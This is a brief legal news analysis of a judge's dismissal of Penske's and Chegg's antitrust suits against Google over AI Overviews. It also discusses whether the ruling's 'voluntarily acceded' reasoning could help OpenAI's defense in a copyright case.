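Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske's suit against Google over AI Overviews, according to *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* (Tobitt, October 1, 2026). He also dismissed a similar case by the education company Chegg. Mehta expressed sympathy for publishers and acknowledged that they lose advertising revenue when summaries keep people from clicking. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so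 the ruling was not a finding about how much traffic Google took.

Penske lost because of its legal theory. It sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, complaining that it couldn't keep its articles out of the summaries without giving up its place in ordinary search results. Mehta found that Google and the publishers had never struck the kind of "formal bargain" an antitrust claim requires. In his view, publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to letting Google crawl their sites for free.

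OpenAI may use that last point, because it says the news plaintiffs gave implied permission for Browse by leaving their sites open to it. But publishers had reason to accept a price of zero from Google when it sent them readers in return, and ChatGPT sends very few. Mehta was also applying antitrust law, which required Penske to show that Google's conduct was illegal. Under copyright law, copying protected work without permission is infringement unless the defendant has a legal defense, which OpenAI and Microsoft have to prove.
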